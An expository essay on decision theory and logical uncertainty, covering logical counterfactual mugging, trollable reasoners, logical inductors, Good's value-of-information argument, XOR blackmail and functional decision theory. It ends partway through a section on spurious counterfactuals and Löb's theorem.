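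An agent can compute the digit as soon as it has the resources and still collect the reward when the digit is even. It loses the reward only if it is the kind of agent whose decision to pay depends on the result.

The deadline also protects you from selection, because Omega can't pick a position with an odd digit if it doesn't know which digits are odd. But if Omega had a head start, it could name a position where you lose and collect $1 from every payer.

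### Agents that learn not to pay

Garrabrant showed that an agent built on a logical inductor doesn't learn to pay in cases like these (the second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*). The agent plays a long series of rounds. In each round, it knows a random bit and can take $5 or $10. The predictor is far more powerful and can tell exactly what the agent would do if given a false value of the bit, but it learns the actual bit only much later. When the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward if the predictor expects that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0.

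The best policy is to take $10 when the bit is 1 and $5 when it is 0. Taking the smaller sum on a 0 corresponds to paying Omega. But the agent knows the bit when it acts. If the bit is 0, there is no reward to win, so $10 is better than $5. If the bit is 1, nothing the agent does now changes what it would do on a 0, so $10 is better again. The agent therefore takes the $10 almost every time and misses the reward. Before it knew the bit, it would have wanted to commit to the best policy, so it isn't reflectively consistent.

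Garrabrant compares this to keeping secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may still decline to answer a question, even though this hurts them somewhat socially, so that declining reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Poker players face the same problem with their cards.

A Bayesian agent could solve it by choosing a policy using the probabilities it had before it saw the bit. A logical inductor's beliefs don't come from conditioning a prior in this way, and Garrabrant adds that universal inductors don't help. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a substitute, but it needs a reliable account of what the agent would have earned by following a different strategy. The lack of such an account also made it hard to say what Omega computes when the digit is odd.

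### When to stop thinking and choose

Demski's practical answer is to choose the policy early and do most of the thinking afterwards (abramdemski, 2017, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*). The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time, uses its rough beliefs to pick a policy, and then runs the inductor much longer so that the policy can use the results. If the full run has n stages, the agent might choose after about log n of them. The agent eventually learns to pay Omega, provided that the digit is too hard to compute at the early stage.

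He calls this a dirty trick. Choosing earlier covers easier claims but relies on cruder beliefs, and the method includes no rule for how early to choose. Soto later commented that no general solution exists. You want to leave out exactly the knowledge that would hurt you, but unless you are lucky, you can only identify it by thinking, which is what you were trying to put off.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests why this case is awkward. In some problems, reasoning updatelessly makes you better off in the situation you are actually in. In counterfactual mugging, the gains go to a possible self that you no longer believe in, so whether the policy is good depends entirely on the starting probabilities. When the claim is mathematical, it isn't clear which starting probabilities to use. For example, if Omega's demand depends on whether some large number is prime, it isn't clear how many quick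 tests for primes you should apply before you decide.

A commenter on that post tried to make the problem precise. In his model, only a long proof can settle the claim. The agent considers only short proofs, and the predictor considers medium-length ones, which are enough to simulate the agent. The agent pays because a short proof shows that paying yields a total of $10,000 − $100 = $9,900 over the two possible answers. But it pays only because it can't find out what would happen if it refused. It can't prove that the claim is hard, so for all it knows, a medium-length proof might settle the claim, and the predictor could then end up rewarding everyone, including agents that refuse.

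The reply was that an agent can often guess that a claim is hard, from experience or from the assumptions behind cryptography, without proving it. The commenter then proposed that the agent spend a short, fixed time choosing a successor and run it, so that the successor would compute the claim when someone offers a bet, and pay when Omega makes its demand, as Slepnev wanted. The successor would still inherit any mistakes in the beliefs the agent used to choose it.

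### Checking the claim when the predictor may be selecting

For a plain bet, computing the digit fully protects you against selection. The predictor makes no forecast, so you have no reward to lose, and you can turn down every bet it has selected against you. Checking is worthwhile whenever it costs less than you would expect to lose by betting without checking.

Once an honest predictor has told you that the digit is even, you can't learn whether the predictor is selecting by checking the digit, because it is even either way. But a policy that depends on your calculation can still protect you, though how much you give up by using it depends on how a fair predictor makes its forecast. The table uses Nesov's stakes and assumes perfect forecasts.

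| Policy | Fair predictor that imagines telling you a false digit | Fair predictor that also changes your calculation | Selecting predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whenever asked | $4,950 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Pay only if your calculation contradicts the predictor | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If you are sure that the predictor is fair, the middle policy is better than always paying only if you are more than 99% confident that a fair predictor would leave your calculation alone. That threshold falls to 97% if there is a 50% chance that the predictor is selecting, and to 81% if the chance is 90%. The middle policy therefore becomes more attractive as you grow more suspicious, but it is still a gamble on how the predictor works.

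It is usually better for the agent to investigate how the predictor selects claims than to work out whether the claim is true. In the thread on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one participant argued that you shouldn't pay an Omega that searches for complicated false statements, even if you were unsure about those statements beforehand. Another would pay even over an obvious contradiction if Omega had chosen it by a process equally likely to pick a true sentence.

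Evidence about the selection procedure works like the first bit in the two-bit example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the predictor is selecting, and the agent can look at a record of how the digit was chosen. An agent that pays without looking expects $2,425, while one that looks and pays only a fair predictor expects 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. At a 99% chance of selection, an agent that can't look should refuse and gets nothing, while one that can look expects $49.50. The agent loses nothing by looking as long as a fair predictor imagines the agent reading the same record when it predicts the response to an even digit.

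If there is no record to read, timing matters. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers an agent that would learn a digit after 1,000 days, so whether it pays can depend on when the predictor, Omega, first appears. If the agent pays only while it doesn't know the digit, a predictor that does know it can exploit the agent by appearing on day 999. An agent that might be facing such a predictor should compute the digit before it commits, even though it could then lose the reward a fair predictor would have given it. If the predictor couldn't have computed the digit either when it named it, it couldn't have chosen the digit to exploit the agent, so the agent does best by committing to pay immediately.

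## Can an oracle that states only truths still exploit the agent?

An agent that can't compute the digit may welcome help. Suppose the predictor shows it mathematical theorems with proofs that the agent can check. A predictor in this role, called an oracle, never states a falsehood, but it chooses which theorems the agent sees and in what order. Its true statements can therefore mislead an agent that doesn't know why it is being shown them.

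### The same truth under different rules

The Monty Hall problem is the best-known example. One of three doors hides a car and the others hide goats. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and lets you switch to door 2. Whether you should switch depends on how he decides which door to open.

| The host's rule | Chance that switching wins, given that he opened door 3 and revealed a goat |
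|---|---|
| Always reveal a goat behind another door, choosing at random if there are two | 2/3 |
| Always reveal a goat behind another door, using door 3 whenever possible | 1/2 |
| Open door 2 or door 3 at random, whatever is behind it | 1/2 |
| Open a door only if the contestant has picked the car | 0 |

Under the first rule, the host has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but opens it only half the time if the car is behind door 1. So door 2 is twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave this answer in 1990, about 10,000 readers wrote in, and most told her she was wrong.

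Suppose the host follows the first rule and a contestant ignores it. She considers only that the opened door hides a goat, so her probability for door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever door he opens. Before the host opens a door, a friend of his can pay her 33 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the car is behind door 1. After the door is open, the friend can sell the ticket back to her for 50 cents. She then loses 17 cents wherever the car is, though nobody has told her anything false. A contestant who took the rule into account would still price the ticket at 33 cents.

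Selective reporting can do more damage when there is more to select from, and an oracle can choose from infinitely many true mathematical statements. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 tosses it lands tails about 100 times, and a reporter who mentions only those tosses can persuade a listener who thinks she is impartial that the coin nearly always lands tails.

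### How to troll a mathematician

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski proves that an adversary can manipulate a certain kind of reasoner using nothing but theorems. The reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence in the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. He assumes that:

- a program can compute these probabilities;
- they respect a logic of provability, in which whatever has a proof is true;
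- no theorem has probability zero;
- the reasoner responds to a proof by conditioning, in the usual Bayesian way, on the fact that the theorem is provable.

The adversary, or "troll", can then push the reasoner's belief as low or as high as it likes for a wide range of claims that the reasoner hasn't yet seen settled. If a claim is undecidable (the axioms neither prove nor refute it), the troll can keep the reasoner's belief swinging forever.

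Demski also gives a simpler version, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant. In this version, the reasoner conditions on the theorem itself, and the reasoner's probabilities only have to obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The target can be any claim x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

1. No program can take any sentence whatever and always return an answer that separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones.
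2. Suppose that, given x, the reasoner assigned every theorem a probability above one half. It would then assign every refutable sentence less than one half, and its probabilities would provide the separation that step 1 rules out. So there is some theorem t with a probability of one half or less, given x.
3. The troll searches for such a t and shows the reasoner a proof of "if x, then t". This is a theorem because t is.
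4. The reasoner rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which made up at least half of its probability for x. It rules out no cases where x is false. The odds on x therefore fall by at least half.
5. To raise belief in x, the troll does the same with "not x". The updated probabilities still satisfy the assumptions, so it can repeat either step.

Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory, implies that you can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may start to doubt the axiom.

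Since t is a theorem, "if x, then t" and "if not x, then t" are both theorems, but the troll states only the first. A reasoner that saw both would learn only that t is true, whereas seeing the first alone makes t look like an awkward consequence of x in particular.

Demski wanted a reasoner that conditions on proofs because he hoped it would be reflectively consistent, responding to each proof as its earlier self would have wanted. His argument explicitly excluded cases like logical counterfactual mugging. Even outside those cases, the theorem creates a dilemma, because a reasoner that conditions on proofs is easier to troll, but one that responds in some other way may want to change itself.

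### Turning theorems into money

Suppose the agent will trade at prices equal to its probabilities. It gives x a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, so it pays the oracle 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if x is true. The oracle then shows it seven theorems, each of which at least halves those odds, leaving them at 9 to 128 or lower. The agent now values the ticket at less than 7 cents, so it sells it back for 10 and loses 80 cents whether or not x is true.

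The oracle can then push the price back up with more theorems and start again. A hundred cycles cost the agent $80. The selecting predictor of the earlier sections had to know the digit to pick a losing claim, but this oracle doesn't need to know whether x is true. It profits from the change in price, so the scheme works even if x is undecidable and the ticket can never be settled.

An agent whose price swings between 90 and 10 cents many times has strong evidence that its model of how the oracle picks theorems is wrong. If the model were correct, the agent's current price would equal the average of the prices it expected later. A price of 90 cents would then have at most a one in nine chance of ever falling to 10 cents, since otherwise the average would be below 90. The return to 90 also has at most a one in nine chance, so a full cycle has at most one chance in 81, and two cycles one in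 6,561.

An oracle can also use theorems to make an agent willing to meet a demand. With the stakes in Garrabrant's example, where you lose $10 or gain $9, paying is worthwhile only if the chance of losing is below 47.4%. An agent that puts the chance at 50% will refuse. But if the oracle shows it one theorem that halves the odds of losing, the chance drops to one third, and an agent that chooses its policy by its current beliefs will expect to gain $2.67 by paying. An oracle that knows the claim goes against the agent can then collect its $10, though this particular trick doesn't work on an updateless agent.

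### Predicting the troll doesn't help

Demski showed in a sequel that even a simple and predictable troll defeats the strategy of anticipating it. You might hope the strategy would work because, if you were already 99% sure of the next theorem, seeing it could hardly change your mind about anything.

The troll targets an undecidable claim x. It lists all the theorems of arithmetic in some fixed order, y₁, y₂, y₃, ..., and proves "if x, then y₁", then "if x, then y₂", and so on. Each proof of "if x, then yₙ" multiplies the agent's odds on x by the probability the agent gave yₙ, assuming x and everything proved so far. If the agent predicts the theorems well, these probabilities are close to 1. Its belief in x stays above some positive level only if the infinite product of these probabilities is greater than zero.

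That product is the probability the agent originally assigned to the whole infinite list, given x. Together, x and the list imply every theorem of arithmetic. An agent that gave them a positive joint probability would have a positive chance of producing a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic by sampling at random from its own beliefs, and no computable set of beliefs allows that. So the product is zero, and the agent's belief in x falls towards zero. This happens even if the agent has far more computing power than the troll and can tell which theorem is coming next.

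An agent that has already proved the next theorem is safe, because it learns nothing new when the troll states it. This works only if the agent proves theorems in an order that doesn't depend on the troll. If it tries to prove whatever the troll is about to show, the troll still controls the order. Demski was less worried about a hostile oracle than about the agent's own search for proofs, which might happen to find theorems in an order that misleads the agent as a troll would.

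### A prior that can't be trolled

The contestant in the Monty Hall problem should condition on "the host opened door 3", which tells her more than "door 3 hides a goat". Sam Eisenstat found a similar approach for theorems, and Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018.

Eisenstat's reasoner models a sequence of sentences drawn at random, one at a time, from a fixed distribution, μ, that gives every sentence positive probability. The sequence skips any sentence that contradicts earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner's probability for a sentence S is the chance that S will appear somewhere in the sequence. When it sees a proof of S, it conditions on S having been the next sentence in the sequence, rather than just on S being true.

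This limits how far belief can move. As long as S is undecided, it might be the next sentence drawn, so its probability can't fall below μ(S). Its negation might also be drawn next, so the probability of S can't rise above 1 − μ(not S). If μ(S) and μ(not S) are both 0.2, the price of a ticket on S stays between 20 and 80 cents, and no choice of theorems can produce the cycle from 90 cents to 10.

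The reasoner's probability for each sentence also settles on a final value, which depends only on which sentences the reasoner is eventually shown, not on the order of the proofs. If these sentences include every theorem of arithmetic, the final probabilities are consistent with all of arithmetic. A program can calculate the reasoner's probabilities at any stage to any accuracy.

A commenter objected that the reasoner is still trollable in a weaker sense. The values of μ add up to 1, so for any positive number ε, only finitely many sentences can have a μ above ε. For all the others, the limits let the price swing from ε to 1 − ε. For example, keeping a claim's price between 10 and 90 cents requires a μ of at least 0.1 for the claim and another 0.1 for its negation. The limits can guarantee this for at most four claims, because a fifth would use up all the probability and leave none for other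 sentences. Pi has infinitely many digits, so an oracle can get wider swings by asking about a different one. The commenter also thought it unnatural to protect only a few of infinitely many sentences that all seem alike.

Eisenstat's reasoner has a model of the announcer, but the model is wrong if the announcer is an oracle with a purpose, and the reasoner never corrects it. Another participant compared the reasoner to someone who watches a person reveal one blue block after another from a pile of red and blue ones, yet always expects the next block to come from the original mixture. The participant called this way of avoiding trolls a bit "cheaty". It limits the damage to each claim, but the reasoner never works out what the oracle is doing.

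### What a logical inductor guarantees

The trollability theorem doesn't apply to a logical inductor, because a logical inductor doesn't condition on theorems. Its guarantee is about money. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market that sets a price for every sentence on each day. A "deductive process" is a computable, growing list of the sentences proved so far. A trader places orders that must vary continuously with the prices, and the time needed to compute its strategy for day n can grow at most polynomially in n.

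On any day, the trader's holdings have a value in each possible world that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with what the process has proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a cycle like the oracle's to prove that prices converge. Suppose the price of some claim kept moving between 10 and 90 cents forever. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it when the price was high. It would earn 80 cents a cycle, so its profit would grow without limit, and since it never owned more than one share, it could lose very little. This would be exploitation, which a logical inductor rules out, so its price for any one claim can complete only finitely many of these cycles.

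Whether this protection holds against an oracle more powerful than the agent depends on how the oracle uses its power. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any deductive process, however long the process takes to compute. An oracle could therefore use vast computing power to arrange its theorems, and the price of each claim would still settle. The trader that would profit from endless cycles only has to track the price, which takes little computation.

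But the guarantee doesn't cover an oracle that uses its computing power to bet. If distant digits of pi are too hard for the inductor's traders, the inductor will price "this digit is even" at about 50 cents. An opponent that can compute the digits will buy the winning side every time and earn about 50 cents per digit, without limit. That opponent isn't one of the polynomial-time traders, so the inductor still meets the criterion. You could define the criterion using more powerful traders, but the inductor would then take longer to run, and an opponent with still more power could beat it.

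The protection on a single claim also has a weakness, because it applies only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every provable claim, how long the price will take to get close to $1 and stay there. The agent knows that the oracle's cycles on a claim must stop, but it doesn't know how much money it will have lost by then.

### Working out why the oracle chose this theorem

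Demski reports in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested a more direct remedy. A reasoner that expected the troll to show it evidence against x could discount that evidence. Similarly, if you know that someone is choosing which balls to show you from a ball pit, you draw different conclusions about the colours than if the balls come out at random. Demski hadn't found a good way to model this kind of discounting.

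He returned to the problem in 2020, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, and found a serious obstacle. He considers a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker, is sure that the speaker is honest, and gives some probability to every computable way the speaker might be generating them. No program can calculate what such a listener should believe about the statements themselves, even if those beliefs only have to meet a minimal standard of consistency.

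Suppose the speaker is listing the theorems of arithmetic. After hearing enough of them, the listener will be more than 50% sure the speaker is doing this. It must then give a probability above one half to every theorem, including those not yet listed, and below one half to every refutable sentence. No program can separate theorems from refutable sentences, so no program can calculate these beliefs.

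The speaker in this argument isn't devious or hard to predict, but the listener may still be unable to calculate what the speaker's whole procedure implies about other sentences, even if it knows exactly which sentence comes next. An agent can avoid this problem by considering a narrower range of speakers, as Eisenstat's reasoner does, but it will then misjudge any oracle outside that range.

### Is the oracle's information worth paying for?

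There is a famous argument that information can't hurt you. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Suppose you can either act now or first learn the answer to some question for free. With P for your probabilities and U for the payoff of act a in state s, the two options are worth:

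acting now: max over a of Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

learning first: Σₑ P(e) × [max over a of Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s)]

where e ranges over the possible answers. The second value is never smaller than the first, because whatever the answer is, you can still do what you would have done without it. It is larger if some answer with a positive probability would lead you to do something better.

The Monty Hall problem shows how true information can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the car is worth $9,000 to you. If the host always reveals a goat and you always switch, your chance of winning rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so his information is worth $3,000. But if he opens a door only when you have picked the car, and you switch because you think he always reveals a goat, you will never win. His information then costs you $3,000, even though it is true and he gives it to you for free.

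Good's proof depends on assumptions that this contestant doesn't meet, and several of them fail for an agent listening to an oracle.

The possible answers have to exclude one another, and the agent has to condition on the one it receives. "Door 2 hides a goat" and "door 3 hides a goat" can both be true, and so can any two theorems. The agent would therefore have to condition on the oracle's choice to show it this theorem, and Demski's 2020 result shows how hard that can be.

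The proof also assumes that the agent's probabilities are coherent. A fully coherent agent is already certain of every theorem, so it would gain nothing from seeing one proved. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent that could use the oracle's help.

Good also assumes that you choose from the same acts whether or not you learn the answer. The oracle can wait to see how a theorem has changed your prices and then offer a trade to suit. In addition, learning the answer must not affect anything that your payoff depends on. As the previous section showed, that fails when a predictor rewards you for what you would have done without the information. (A proof about the agent's own choice can cause further trouble.)

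Information may not be worth having even when nobody is trying to exploit you. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general statement. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das argues that it conflicts with the plausible views that your evidence can establish substantial facts about the outside world and that you should update by conditioning on that evidence. Das finds that, given some further assumptions, these views allow a rational inquiry to be biased, and that free evidence from such an inquiry may not be worth gathering.

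It can still make sense to pay an oracle if the agent chooses the question. The ordinary bet costs $100 and pays $10,000 if the digit is odd, so it is worth $4,900 to an agent that bets blind. If an oracle first proves whether the digit is odd, the agent bets only when it will win, which is worth 0.5 × $9,900 = $4,950. The proof is worth up to $50. The oracle's motives don't matter, because it has to answer the agent's question and the agent learns from the answer whether it would win.

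A theorem that the oracle picks is usually worth much less. At these stakes you should bet unless the chance of winning is below 1%, so a hint that lowers it from one half to one third is worth nothing to you, even if you could trust it, because you would still bet. The oracle can nevertheless profit from the hint if you will trade at your new price.

The agent can protect itself without working out how the oracle chooses its theorems, by paying only for proofs that settle its own questions and refusing to trade with an oracle at prices that the oracle's theorems have moved. This policy is easy to follow and stops the 80-cent cycle at the first sale, but it also means turning down some good trades with helpful oracles.

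## What if the claim is about whether the agent will pay?

A digit of pi is even or odd regardless of what the agent does. A predictor can also raise a claim that is true partly because of how the agent will respond to it.

Suppose you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what you would do if it wrote to you. It then sends you a letter explaining that it wrote because either the rumour is false and you will pay it $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and you will not pay. Should you pay?

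*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) calls this case XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". The predictor didn't bring the termites and can't remove them, so it isn't really threatening you. The case has the same structure as Evidential Blackmail, a stock market case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). An AI that trades shares estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI from its source code writes to it on the same terms, asking for $100 million.

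### Paying for good news

An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about whether there are termites. If it pays, the letter can be true only if there are no termites, so it loses $1,000. If it refuses, the letter can be true only if there are termites, so it loses $1,000,000. It therefore pays. The AI with the shares also pays, because it loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses.

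A CDT agent refuses to pay. The house either has termites or it doesn't, and the agent is $1,000 better off in both cases if it keeps its money.

A UDT agent also refuses, because it compares the two policies as if the letter had not yet arrived. If the chance of termites is 1%, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
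| Refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

Paying changes which letters arrive but not how often there are termites. A payer loses an extra $990 on average, all of which goes to the predictor. In the stock-market version, an AI that pays loses an average of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

Paying doesn't even give the agent extra information. Someone who knows they would refuse can infer that they have termites if the letter arrives, and that they don't if no letter comes. Someone who knows they would pay draws the opposite inferences and learns just as much, but has to pay whenever they don't have termites.

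Unlike in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying never earns the agent anything here. An updateless agent can therefore pay Omega in counterfactual mugging and still refuse to pay when it gets the letter.

### When the predictor makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor for simplicity. Suppose instead that it is right about you with probability q, whether or not you would pay and whether or not there are termites. The odds of termites start at 1 to 99. If you refuse, the letter multiplies these odds by q/(1 − q), and if you pay, it divides them by the same amount. Once the letter has arrived, an EDT agent compares these losses:

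| Accuracy (q) | Expected loss if you pay | Expected loss if you refuse | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays |
| 99% | $1,102 | $500,000 | Pays |
| 60% | $7,689 | $14,925 | Pays |
| 51% | $10,612 | $10,404 | Refuses |

The two losses are equal at an accuracy of about 51.3%, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss can get the agent to pay. The threshold is low because the damage is a thousand times the payment. In the stock-market version, where the demand is two thirds of the possible loss, the researcher would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

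A policy of paying loses money however accurate the predictor is. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, an agent with this policy receives a letter with probability 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 59.8%, so it loses an average of $598 to the predictor. Paying has no effect on the termites.

### Can EDT avoid paying?

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT in an older case, the smoking lesion, where a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Eells replied that an agent can notice its own craving, and once it has, choosing to smoke is no further evidence of the lesion.

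This reply, known as the tickle defence, doesn't help with an infallible predictor, which responds to the choice itself rather than to a craving behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly. The defence works better against a predictor that only reads your general disposition. If you know your disposition, you already know what the predictor expected, so you would learn nothing more about the termites from a surprising refusal.

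The agent wouldn't learn of its mistake from experience either. If it usually paid but refused a few letters at random to see what happened, an infallible predictor would foresee those refusals, so the agent would find termites every time it refused.

Evidentialists have a better reply if the agent can prepare. Before any letter arrives, committing to refuse isn't evidence of termites, and it saves an average of $990. An EDT agent would spend up to $990 to make that commitment, or arrange to leave the predictor's letters unopened. But an EDT agent that hadn't thought of this in time would still pay, and avoiding a true letter is an odd way for an agent to protect itself.

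A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* argued that blackmail is essentially a violent attack, and that losing to an attacker doesn't show that a decision theory is bad. Attackers who hated causal decision theorists could make CDT look just as bad. The predictor in this problem, however, doesn't single out followers of EDT. It sends the same letters to anyone who would pay, for whatever reason, and an EDT agent would be safe if it refused.

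The trouble can also arise without a superhuman predictor. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a prisoner, John, whose captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. He goes through two rounds, and his captors erase his memory after each decision. In each round, a light flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure the light is red in any later round. He is certain that he will decide the same way each time he sees red.

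If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, he may have rigged the red light himself, so it is weaker evidence and the chance is between 50% and 90%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay to make a bad sign less informative, while under CDT and functional decision theory he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein think this case is stronger evidence than XOR blackmail for the charge that EDT manages the news. They acknowledge that EDT would probably give a different answer if it also required a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that the agent would still endorse the choice on the assumption of having made it.

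Their argument also depends on a disputed view of evidence. On a rival view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, and paying no longer makes torture look less likely.

The same dispute affects another defence of EDT, which is that you might be the copy in the predictor's simulation. This possibility makes your reasoning more updateless. Treutlein (2017) applies the idea in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, and *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* finds it a clearer way for EDT to succeed in the transparent Newcomb's problem than committing in advance.

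Whether an EDT agent pays after reading the termite letter depends on how it treats the evidence. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation of the agent reading the letter. On the view that rescues John, the agent learns only that it or its copy reads the letter at least once, which was certain to happen. The chance of termites stays at 1%, so the agent expects to lose $10,990 by paying and $10,000 by refusing, as in the table of policies, and it refuses.

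But you might give twice the weight to a situation in which both you and the copy read the letter. Then the expected loss is $6,020 from paying and $19,802 from refusing, so an EDT agent still pays. With this weighting, the agent would refuse only if the predictor ran at least 20 simulations. If the predictor makes its forecast without simulating anyone, this defence isn't available.

### Functional decision theory

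Yudkowsky and Soares use the letter to argue for functional decision theory (FDT), which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also defends. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) defines FDT as choosing the output of your decision algorithm that has the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". These instances can include a predictor's model of you.

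Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what they call subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. If you imagine the sum having a different answer, you should imagine both displays changing. Similarly, an FDT agent that imagines deciding differently also imagines an accurate predictor having made a different forecast. Termites don't compute anything about the agent's decision, so the agent imagines the same chance of termites whether it pays or refuses.

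FDT and CDT agents both refuse to pay when they get the letter, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose you have termites and refused to pay. According to CDT, the letter would still have come if you had paid, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. According to FDT, the letter wouldn't have come.

The difference matters in what Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret unless her victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She predicts perfectly whether the victim will pay, and runs the program only if she foresees payment. Once it is running, CDT and EDT agents pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, so she can safely blackmail them. FDT agents would refuse, so she doesn't blackmail them. A policy of refusing therefore prevents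 the threat, whereas refusing to pay after the termite letter only saves the fee.

CDT agents also refuse the termite letter, so XOR blackmail gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that among people already facing a fallible blackmailer, those who follow CDT do better than those who follow FDT. FDT agents have an advantage only if you also count how rarely they receive such threats. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but points out that the engineer could instead build a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruining a blackmailer to giving in. This would deter blackmail without a new decision theory.

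He also describes a case in which FDT seems to make people's lives worse. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells you to have the child, and you have a much worse life than someone who follows CDT. A defender could reply that this comparison leaves out the people who never existed because their fathers decided against children. As with blackmail, the two sides disagree about whether to judge a theory only by how people fare in a situation or also by who gets into it.

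Schwarz's more technical objection is that FDT requires an agent to consider what would happen if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, which is mathematically impossible. Since a mathematical falsehood implies every statement, an FDT agent that reasoned as mathematicians do could conclude that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would leave the opaque box empty, and also that it would leave the box full. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't said how to avoid this. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who would make a particular choice, which is at least possible.

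### Proofs about actions the agent never takes

The danger is clear for an agent that decides by proving theorems. If it never refuses, the statement "if I refuse, I will lose a million dollars" is true because the "if" part is false, even if nothing would happen to the agent if it refused.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies this problem in a model that Slepnev devised in 2011. The agent knows its own program and the program of its world. For each available action, it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff", then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10. It should prove that taking the $5 earns $5 and taking the $10 earns $10, and choose the $10. But it may find a proof that taking the $10 earns nothing.

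The explanation uses Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic. According to the theorem, such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for a statement S only when it can also prove S itself.

To see why, take a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can prove that if L has a proof, S is true. It can also prove that L has a proof, so it can prove S. If the system can also prove that S is true whenever S has a proof, it can conclude that S is true. This reasoning started by supposing that L has a proof, so it establishes "if L has a proof, then S is true", which is equivalent to L. L therefore has a proof, and S follows.

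In the game with $5 and $10, take S to be "the agent takes the $5".

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the $5. Then there is also a proof that it doesn't take the $10.
2. From this follows a proof of "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing", because the "if" part is false.
3. Suppose the agent searches in an order that turns up this proof before the proof that taking the $10 earns $10. It compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5.
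4. So if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, it does take the $5. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 3 and prove this conditional.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that the agent takes the $5. If the system proves only truths, the agent does take it.

The agent makes no logical error, and everything it proves is true. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because the agent never takes the $10. Researchers who study these agents call such a statement a spurious counterfactual.

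Benson-Tilsen notes that the argument works only if the agent knows enough about the order of its own search to carry out step 3. If the argument always worked, the agent could also prove that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

### A program that looks for the misleading proof

Slepnev showed that an opponent can set this trap deliberately. The agent reads its opponent's source code before choosing a move. The opponent's program searches through possible proofs until it finds a particular misleading one, and the agent then comes across the result.

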